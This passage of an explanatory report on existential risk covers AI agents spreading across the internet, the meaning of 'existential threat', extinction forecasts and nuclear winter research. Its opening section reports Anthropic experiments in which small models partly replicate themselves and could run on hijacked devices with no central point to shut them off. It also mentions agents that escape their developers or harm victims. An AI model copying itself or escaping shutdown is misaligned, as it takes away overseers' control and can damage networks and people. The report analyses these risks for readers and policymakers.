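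Anthropic answered some of these objections in October. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) reports that in the company's experiments, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They did replicate across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models might combine the computing power of cheap hijacked devices, and that at past rates of improvement they could be able to spread on their own by the end of 2026.

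This is difficult but not absurd, given the sizes involved. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes. A cheap smart television might have two gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least eight televisions. It would run very slowly because they would have to pass data to one another over home internet connections. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Cyprus Mail that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and detected some "vendor exaggeration".

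More worryingly, Anthropic says such a network would have no central point to shut off. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers in 2008 and 2009, and defenders contained it largely by registering the web addresses it checked for instructions. That method would fail against a model that could make its own decisions without waiting for instructions.

Amodei's estimate of the damage is easier to defend than his description of the attack. The CrowdStrike update affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers and still grounded flights around the world. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an incident does not have to involve the whole internet "to be a disaster". NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage with ordinary malicious software. An attack that did hundreds of billions would have to be tens of times worse, but it would not have to control every network. Homeland Security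 Newswire points out that most people cannot test frontier models and have to trust the companies that build them. Independent researchers could help by trying to repeat Anthropic's experiments.

They would also need to be careful not to blame AI for every failure. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The American homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact suspected superintelligence, although he himself was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

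### The five questions

| Question | The internet | AI agents on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst single event? | About $10 billion in damage, with few deaths that anyone has traced | Unknown |
| How many people could cause it? | Anyone who can write or buy an effective attack program | Developers whose agents escape, and anyone who can direct a capable model |
| Is there a scarce physical input? | Not for an attacker, who needs only an ordinary computer | Yes, chips, unless models can run on hijacked devices |
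| Is harm visible in time to correct it? | Outages usually are, but hidden flaws can last for decades | Sometimes, though OpenAI noticed its agents' activity after the victim did |
| Can it act without a user's instruction to do harm? | A worm can spread further than intended, using methods its author chose | Yes, and agents can find new methods |

Releasing software first and repairing it later has worked tolerably well on the internet because most failures were local or brief and someone could install the repair. This approach could still work for AI agents that need a data centre, since the company or cloud provider can disconnect them. If agents become able to run on millions of ordinary devices, nobody will be able to disconnect them, and the useful precautions will be the ones developers took before release.

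## What "existential threat" means

An internet outage that lasted for months might bring down a government without coming close to ending humanity. Whether it would be an existential threat depends on what might stop existing. In politics, the term usually means a threat to a state or a way of life. In September 2024, the UN General Assembly held a meeting on "the existential threats posed by sea-level rise", which might make low-lying countries such as Tuvalu disappear. Philosophers who write about existential risk mean a threat to humanity as a whole.

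### Four meanings and four cases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, with an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

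*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) kept this idea and divided it into four classes: humanity goes extinct early; it survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology possible; it reaches that level in a way that is incurably bad; or it reaches that level in good shape but later ruins its prospects. By this definition, a peaceful world that stayed at roughly today's level of technology for ever would have suffered an existential catastrophe, which many people would find odd.

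In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

Others use "existential risk" to mean only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, describes this as the more common usage. A 2022 US law on catastrophic risks also defines the term this way.

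A *global catastrophic risk* is a weaker notion, because humanity may recover from the catastrophe. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2008 that 10 million deaths would qualify. The threshold in a 2022 forecasting tournament was much higher, at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. COVID-19 meets the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one.

The four meanings give different answers in four test cases.

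| Case | Existential threat, in the political sense | Global catastrophic risk | Existential risk (Bostrom and Ord) | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sea removes an island state | Yes, for that state | No | No | No |
| A war kills half of humanity | Yes, for many states | Yes | Only if civilisation never recovers | No |
| A world dictatorship lasts for ever | Yes, for every free society | Yes, unless the definition counts only deaths | Yes | No |
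| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Climate change may therefore be an existential threat to Tuvalu without being an existential risk to humanity.

A war that killed half of humanity would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s. That would be enough people to rebuild, if they still had farmland, tools and knowledge. People who disagree about whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe mostly disagree about whether the survivors would recover.

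A permanent dictatorship can be an existential threat even if it kills nobody. *Existential risk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, lists permanent global totalitarianism beside extinction, whereas Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, though horrible. The difference is entirely whether the dictatorship is permanent, which nobody living under it could check. Sam Altman fears that one person or company might use AI to impose its views on everyone, but this would be an existential risk only if nobody could ever undo it.

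The title of Benthall (2026), *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, borrows a phrase from the AI researcher Samuel Marks. Benthall asks what could possibly be as bad as extinction. Defenders of the broad definition would say that a permanent tyranny could be, although someone who thinks even an oppressed life is worth living may disagree.

AI also complicates the idea of extinction. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be human. If AI systems killed all humans and survived, humanity in this sense would not be extinct. That would not necessarily reassure Bostrom, since he denies that intelligence is enough to make a future worth having.

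### How a danger becomes an emergency

Politicians who call something an existential threat usually want someone to act. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained this process, which they called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

1. A speaker, usually one with some authority, announces a threat to survival.
2. The speaker identifies the thing under threat, which may be a state, a culture, an industry or the whole species.
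3. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim. If it does not, the speaker has only attempted securitisation.
4. The audience then tolerates an exceptional measure that it would normally resist, such as secret spending or the suspension of certain rights.

The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 followed these steps. President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the country and its way of life, and Congress agreed. Within 45 days of the attacks, he had signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance.

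By September 2026, this process had begun for AI, but its audience was divided. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Klare (2026) describes how the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that its developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Six days later, Senator Bernie Sanders told a conference that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes". He wanted to pause the building of AI data centres and ban superintelligence through an agreement with China. Two members of the House, one from each party, had introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down a misbehaving system quickly. President Trump, however, called the warnings a "hoax".

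Some of these proposals are less exceptional than the warnings behind them. A rule that a dangerous machine must have an off switch is ordinary safety regulation, and Congress could pass it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. An international ban on a whole line of research would be much closer to what Buzan and his colleagues had in mind.

Other officials describe a different kind of emergency when they call for a second Manhattan Project. They present a Chinese lead in AI as a threat to the United States, and building AI faster as the exceptional measure needed to counter it. According to *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a member of his doctoral committee, the political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, thought that treating threats to the species as matters of national security could make them worse. He argued that each state's survival increasingly depends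 on what other states do. If he was right, a government that hurries to build a dangerous system for its own protection also endangers itself.

Calling AI an existential threat can bring it money and attention that would otherwise go to more familiar problems. It can also give rivals a common interest, because neither gains if everyone dies. But the label can also be used to justify emergency powers, which may outlast the emergency. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and governments can change course. The label can also encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that CISAC warns about. An official who sees only survival or extinction may neglect the many bad outcomes in between.

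Some critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured the concerns of ordinary readers, but legislators have limited time and might still neglect one problem for the other.

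Securitisation theory deliberately leaves aside whether a danger is real. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction also needs to know how likely extinction is and how bad it would be.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater".

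Judged by deaths alone, he looks wrong. With today's population of about 8.3 billion, the war that kills 99% causes more than 8.2 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 83 million. But those 83 million people might have rebuilt civilisation, and their descendants might have lived on Earth for another billion years. Bostrom puts a number on the loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time and each lives for a century, the future could contain

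1,000,000,000 people × 1,000,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

That is more than a million lives for every person now alive, without counting anyone who might live in space.

Parfit was roughly right about what most people think. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a similar comparison, using a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of Parfit's 99%. Fewer than a quarter of their British participants thought the difference between 80% and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. But about three-quarters thought so in another group, who were told that the survivors would go on to have a very long and very good future.

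Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion because they believe that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, extinction harms only those who die in it, because people who are never born do not miss anything. Jan Narveson expressed the underlying idea in 1973 when he said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Pollution that will poison people in 300 years raises a difficulty for this view, sensible as it seems. A decision to allow the pollution would also change who meets whom and which children are born, so its eventual victims would owe their existence to it. It therefore seems hard to say that the decision made them worse off, yet most of us think it would be wrong.

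David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but doubts that there will be so many. If the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, for ever, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries on average, and removing the entire risk in this century would raise the average to six. The billion-year future matters only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there. Many people who worry about existential risk do expect this, because they think we live in an unusually dangerous period, but they need to explain what would end it. Thorstad's argument is a problem for anyone who calls the risk high to make it seem important.

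The future might also be bad. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that his account assumes it is better to be alive than not, and a pessimist could point to wars, slavery and factory farms. Most people do not think their lives are worse than not existing, which is some reason for hope about their descendants. But it is little evidence about the lives of animals or of people under a permanent dictatorship.

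Someone can care a great deal about the last 1% of people without adding up future lives. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do now, such as cancer research or keeping a tradition alive, would lose its point if they knew that nobody would come after them. On this view, extinction is especially bad, but not a million times worse than every other disaster.

### Does naming extinction justify any cost?

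Homeland Security Newswire objected in September 2026 that when extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable. The severity of an outcome, it added, tells us little about its probability. Benthall's essay contains a formula that helps to locate the problem:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what could be lost. Counting every life until the sun burns out makes it enormous, and people may then forget that the other two terms are only guesses. Benthall also complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard.

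The usual reply is that even a small chance of a huge loss deserves attention. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes this argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had agreed to advise an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman founded after announcing that he would turn to AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × 8.3 billion is 8.3 million.

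An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would also delay new medicines, and that a million people would die as a result. The delay is worthwhile, on a simple count of lives, if

reduction in the probability of extinction × lives lost in extinction > 1,000,000

Counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the delay has to reduce the probability by at least one in 8,300, or about 0.012 percentage points, to be justified. If the risk is 10%, the delay must remove about a thousandth of it. If the risk is one in a million, the delay is a mistake even if it removes the danger completely. The case for delay therefore depends on the probability, as the critics want.

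With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, reducing the probability by one in 10 billion is enough to justify the delay. Nobody could measure such a small change, so anyone who imagines that the delay might help can claim that it is justified. Nor could anyone rule out that the delay would *raise* the probability by the same amount, perhaps by allowing a more reckless country to take the lead. In that case, by the same calculation, the delay would be unjustified.

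So the objection succeeds against arguments that rely on astronomical numbers and tiny probabilities, but it does not apply to Gowers's argument, which depends only on the people alive today. Bostrom himself describes maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

One could also ignore very small probabilities altogether, but small risks add up. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible, because a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it. If 10,000 laboratories each run an independent one-in-20,000 risk of releasing a deadly virus, each can ignore its own risk under Buffon's rule, yet there is a 39% chance that at least one will release it.

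### Estimates from Ord and a forecasting tournament

Estimates of the probability of extinction vary far more than most people's estimates of ordinary risks. Ord gave some of the best known in *The Precipice*. Others come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next year or two, and experts in dangers such as AI and nuclear war.

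The table compares Ord's figures with the superforecasters' medians. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives his estimates for nuclear war and climate change. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, compares most of his other estimates with the forecasts.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 |
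|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Not asked | Not asked |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 1% | 9% |

Ord's numbers include collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, and they cover a period ending about 20 years later than the extinction forecasts. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) applies Ord's total to extinction alone.

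Whether nuclear war or AI ranks as the greater threat depends on the definition. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

The tournament lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. They made forecasts in four stages, working in teams for part of the time, and wrote down their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments. The pandemic figures in the table come from a separate survey afterwards, because some funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might give people dangerous ideas.

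Forecasts for years as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say about those years. This encourages effort, but it measures knowledge of other forecasters more directly than knowledge of the future. The participants who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction.

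Experts were much more pessimistic than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The experts' figure for extinction from AI was 3%. In the invented example above, a year's delay would have to remove about 1/250 of the AI risk to be worthwhile on the experts' estimate, and about 1/30 on the superforecasters'.

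The institute found that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. In proportion, however, they disagreed almost as much about nuclear extinction as about AI. The experts' median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, and their AI estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. People who were more worried about one danger also tended to be more worried about the others, so some of the disagreement may reflect a general outlook and have little to do with AI.

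The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

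### What later evidence can and cannot settle

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. In July of that year AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Both were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

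The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy was unrelated to what people believed about long-term risk, so the evidence does not support concluding that the experts are also right about extinction. The superforecasters' own answers give a better reason to raise their figure. Those who answered a further survey after the tournament said they would raise their estimate of extinction by AI from about 0.2% to 1% if they knew that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Faster progress makes that more likely, so by their own reasoning the risk should now be higher.

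More recent figures are often higher. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most had chosen to work on the problem because it worried them. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers aren't based on data and seem more scientific than they are. Her article also quotes Hubinger's figure for the next decade and then misdescribes it as a forecast for 2030.

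Other specialists rank the dangers differently. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that between an escaped AI and an escaped virus that kills millions, "the worry is the virus". James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis says in the same article that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. This might explain some of the public alarm about AI, but it could equally mean that people have become too relaxed about nuclear weapons.

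Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can calculate its risk from past cases as an insurer does for house fires. The essay on Sears therefore classes extinction as a matter of uncertainty and treats the percentages as statements of confidence. Ord similarly offers his numbers as rough orders of magnitude and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. That range seems too narrow, given that careful forecasters differ from him by a factor of 26 on AI.

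The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. The institute asked American college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. When it gave them examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median was one in 15 million. Experts who have thought about the subject for years are probably harder to sway, but the tournament did not test this.

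None of this makes the risk zero. Bostrom points out that even an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether there is a lion inside. Examining physical evidence would be more useful than asking more people to guess at the risk, and such evidence exists for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

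## Nuclear war as an existential threat

Nuclear war was the first human-made danger that leading scientists widely described as a threat to the species. On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which he had signed with ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, who had died in April. The signatories wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. They were more afraid of fallout, the radioactive dust that had sickened Japanese fishermen after an American hydrogen bomb test the year before. They warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might bring "universal death", sudden for a minority and slow for everyone else.

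Russell and the scientists called this outcome possible rather than certain, and they admitted that nobody knew how far lethal fallout would spread. Fallout now seems less dangerous to distant countries than they feared, because the hourly radiation dose falls to about a hundredth of its initial level within two days. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that humanity would survive a war of 10,000 megatons, though it expected serious damage to the ozone layer.

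### Kahn's case that a country could recover

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that it was worth planning for the aftermath of even a terrible nuclear war. He listed possible American death tolls from 2 million to 160 million and guessed that the economy would take from one year to a century to recover, depending on the toll. He thought that small towns and farms could rebuild the cities. Fallout would cause more cancers and birth defects, he believed, but war would not prevent "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants" (quoted in a Common Dreams essay). The reviewer James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder".

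Kahn was right that 2 million deaths and 160 million deaths are very different outcomes, and that a government might be able to influence which one occurred. His estimates of how long recovery would take had much weaker support. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, and no industrial economy had ever lost almost nine-tenths of its population in a few days. He also assumed that survivors could grow food in normal sunlight.

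Common Dreams calls the heads of today's AI companies "the Herman Kahns of our time". The comparison fits their willingness to keep building something that might kill millions of people. But Kahn tried to persuade the public that nuclear war was less dangerous than they feared, whereas Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have asked people to take the danger of AI more seriously.

### The nuclear winter papers

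In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues calculated that a large war might cool the interiors of continents to well below freezing, even in summer. They called this nuclear winter. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

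These first calculations left out the moderating effect of the oceans. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that better models in the following years weakened the most extreme predictions but still supported catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers. Sagan concluded that a country could destroy itself by launching a successful first strike, because the smoke from its enemy's cities would ruin its own harvests. Edward Teller, who in 1942 had worried about igniting the atmosphere, replied that the science was too uncertain to support such claims.

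A partial test came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Most of it stayed within a few kilometres of the ground and soon washed out, so the cooling was mainly local. Oil well fires differ from city fires, but Sagan had been too confident about how high smoke would rise.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

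Nuclear winter would begin with explosions setting cities on fire, which would produce soot. If enough soot reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it could block sunlight for years. Growing seasons would then become colder and shorter, and harvests would fail. Scientists have measured parts of this process and rely on computer models for the rest.

Most measurements of burning cities come from the Second World War. The Hiroshima bomb burned about 13 square kilometres and caused a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one column of hot air and pull in winds from every side. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful but did not cause a firestorm. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the conditions for a firestorm that weapons experts drew from wartime fires, including light winds and at least 40 kg of fuel per square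 metre. No nuclear weapon has exploded over a modern city of concrete and plastic, so estimates of how such a city would burn rely on models.

The amount of soot is also an estimate. In simplified form, researchers calculate it as

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share that burns × share that becomes soot × share that escapes the rain

Experiments and wildfires provide some evidence for how much of the burned fuel becomes soot and how much of the soot escapes the rain. The figures for the amount of fuel are rougher. For India and Pakistan, Toon and colleagues estimated fuel from population density, then halved the estimate because their data came from richer countries. Suppose that 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres holding 250 kg of fuel per square metre, that all of it burns, that 2% becomes soot, and that 80% of the soot escapes the rain. The result is 5.2 million tonnes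 of soot. An error in any one term changes the result in proportion, so if only half the fuel burned, there would be half as much soot.

*Nuclear Famine* (Bivens, 2022) describes how soot from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose to 12 kilometres, then climbed to 23 kilometres in the stratosphere over two months as sunlight warmed it and the air around it. This confirms that soot can lift itself, but the fires put only a few thousand tonnes into the stratosphere, less than 1% of the 5 million tonnes assumed for the smallest nuclear war that researchers usually model. How high smoke from a burning city would rise depends on the heat of the fire and the moisture in the air, which researchers have to simulate.

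Volcanoes provide evidence that particles in the stratosphere cool the ground. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815, and the next year Europe and the north-eastern United States had crop failures and hunger. But volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs it, so estimates of soot's effects on climate come from models. In one simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, described by the science magazine Eos, sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and rainfall by about 58%. The average temperature fell to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years.

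Farmers' records show how frost and drought affect crops, but not how wheat grows after months of dim light. Jehn (2026) notes in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that nobody has calibrated crop models for such conditions. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, are growing plants in chambers to find out how they respond.

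### How many people might starve?

Lili Xia and colleagues combined these stages in 2022. They simulated the climate after six hypothetical nuclear wars, estimated the effect on crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could still feed. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between the United States and Russia.

| Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of the second year |
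|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 260 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 930 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| About 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | Over 5 billion |

The smallest war would reduce the world's calorie production by only about 7% over the first five years, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. Xia and colleagues estimated that this could still cause 260 million deaths because they assumed that every country would stop exporting food, which would leave importers far worse off than the average. Britain would suffer badly. France, which normally exports a lot of food, would do fairly well after the smaller wars, and Australia would have enough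 even after the severe ones.

Bivens, who wrote for a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, emphasises that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people. The table supports this figure less well than the smaller totals. He puts the two countries' weapons at between 5 and 40 kilotons, but that toll requires at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. He acknowledges that the largest scenarios may need more weapons than the two countries have. With 15-kiloton weapons, the famine would kill between a quarter of a billion and almost a billion people, which would still be a far greater disaster than either world war.

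The end of trade is an assumption about politics. Jehn describes a 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues, who assumed instead that trade would continue and that countries would quickly move crops to warmer regions and produce unusual foods such as seaweed. They found that these measures might prevent most or even all of the famine deaths. Jehn wrote with help from ALLFED, which promotes such foods, but he acknowledges that continued trade is a weak assumption. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, a much smaller shock, several countries banned exports to protect their own people. Together, the two studies suggest that there could be enough food for everyone but that nobody has a plan for distributing it.

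### The dispute over soot

The most serious challenge to these numbers comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) modelled the smallest war, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated the amount of soot and placed it high in the atmosphere of a climate model. Reisner's team simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, and rain removed most of that within two months. In the simulations, the world cooled slightly for up to five years, but there was never a nuclear winter.

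When Reisner's team simulated 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, as Michael Mills and colleagues had done in 2014 with the same climate model, they got a similar cooling. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot would do once it was high in the atmosphere, but disagree about how much would get there.

Alan Robock, who later signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, published a rebuttal with colleagues in 2019. Reisner's team had taken its buildings and vegetation from a suburb of Atlanta, and Robock's group objected that the area included a golf course and houses with large gardens. They calculated that it held about 9 kg of fuel per square metre, far too little for a firestorm and less than a tenth of their estimate for any of the Indian or Pakistani targets. They also criticised the simulation because the fire lasted only 40 minutes and burned in dry air. In moist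 air, water vapour condenses as smoke rises and releases heat that pushes the smoke higher.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team conceded that it had not simulated a firestorm and that the effect of moisture needed more research. The team had also run new simulations with more fuel. According to Hess, raising the fuel to 720 kg per square metre increased the soot only about sixfold because the fire ran short of oxygen. The team added that it had exaggerated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the burned fuel turned into soot. Six times 3.7 million tonnes is about 22 million, and dividing by 10 to 100 gives 0.2 to 2.2 million tonnes, well below the 5 million that Mills used.

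The Los Alamos team also argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smother many of the fires. It is reasonable to doubt that Hiroshima, a largely wooden city, is typical. But the team simulated an American suburb, which is a poor substitute for Karachi, and left out moisture, which removed one of the main ways for smoke to rise. Jehn reports that outsiders cannot easily obtain the team's data and code, so they cannot repeat its calculations. Many of the studies that predict severe cooling also depend on the same few sets of simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

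A third group, from Lawrence Livermore, the other American laboratory best known for designing nuclear weapons, modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). Jehn cites it as evidence that the result depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down nuclear winter, because the prospect of one makes a first strike look self-defeating. That is a good reason to ask for their code, but it does not show that their physics is wrong. Some of the university scientists openly want disarmament, which could bias their work too.

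### What the official reviews found

At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. Its committee examined existing research and ran no simulations of its own. It proposed that researchers study wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. Many earlier studies had assumed that countries would fire tens of thousands of weapons, more than now exist. Some had assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, but the committee thought about half was more likely.

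The committee did not decide between Robock and Reisner. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond to the damage. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. The committee was not asked to study fallout, so its report covers only part of the harm that a war would do.

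In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, 144 countries voted in favour, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel's instructions cover radiation, climate, health, farming and the economy, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a public consultation the panel held in New York in April 2026. The panel also scheduled a session in Geneva for that September. Its report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of its kind since 1988.

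### Warheads and limits

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that 12,241 remained in January 2025.

| Country | Warheads, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 |
| United States | 5,177 |
| China | 600 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
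| North Korea | 50 |

The Russian and American totals include more than 2,600 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Each country had about 1,700 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, and thousands more in storage.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, counting each bomber as one warhead. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving no legal limit on either country's long-range weapons.

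The largest war that Xia models uses about 4,400 warheads, more than the United States and Russia together had deployed in 2025. New START has ended and no treaty has replaced it, so both countries can legally load stored warheads onto missiles that carry fewer than they could. This makes the worst scenario easier to reach, although it does not by itself make a war more likely.

### Would humanity survive?

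A war between the United States and Russia could plausibly kill billions of people, and the death toll would not depend entirely on soot. Hundreds of millions might die in the attacks. Jehn cites research in which the loss of fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies reduces harvests by up to 70% in some places, and these losses would partly add to any damage from the cold. A famine on that scale is less certain after a war between India and Pakistan, because it depends much more on whether their cities would produce firestorms.

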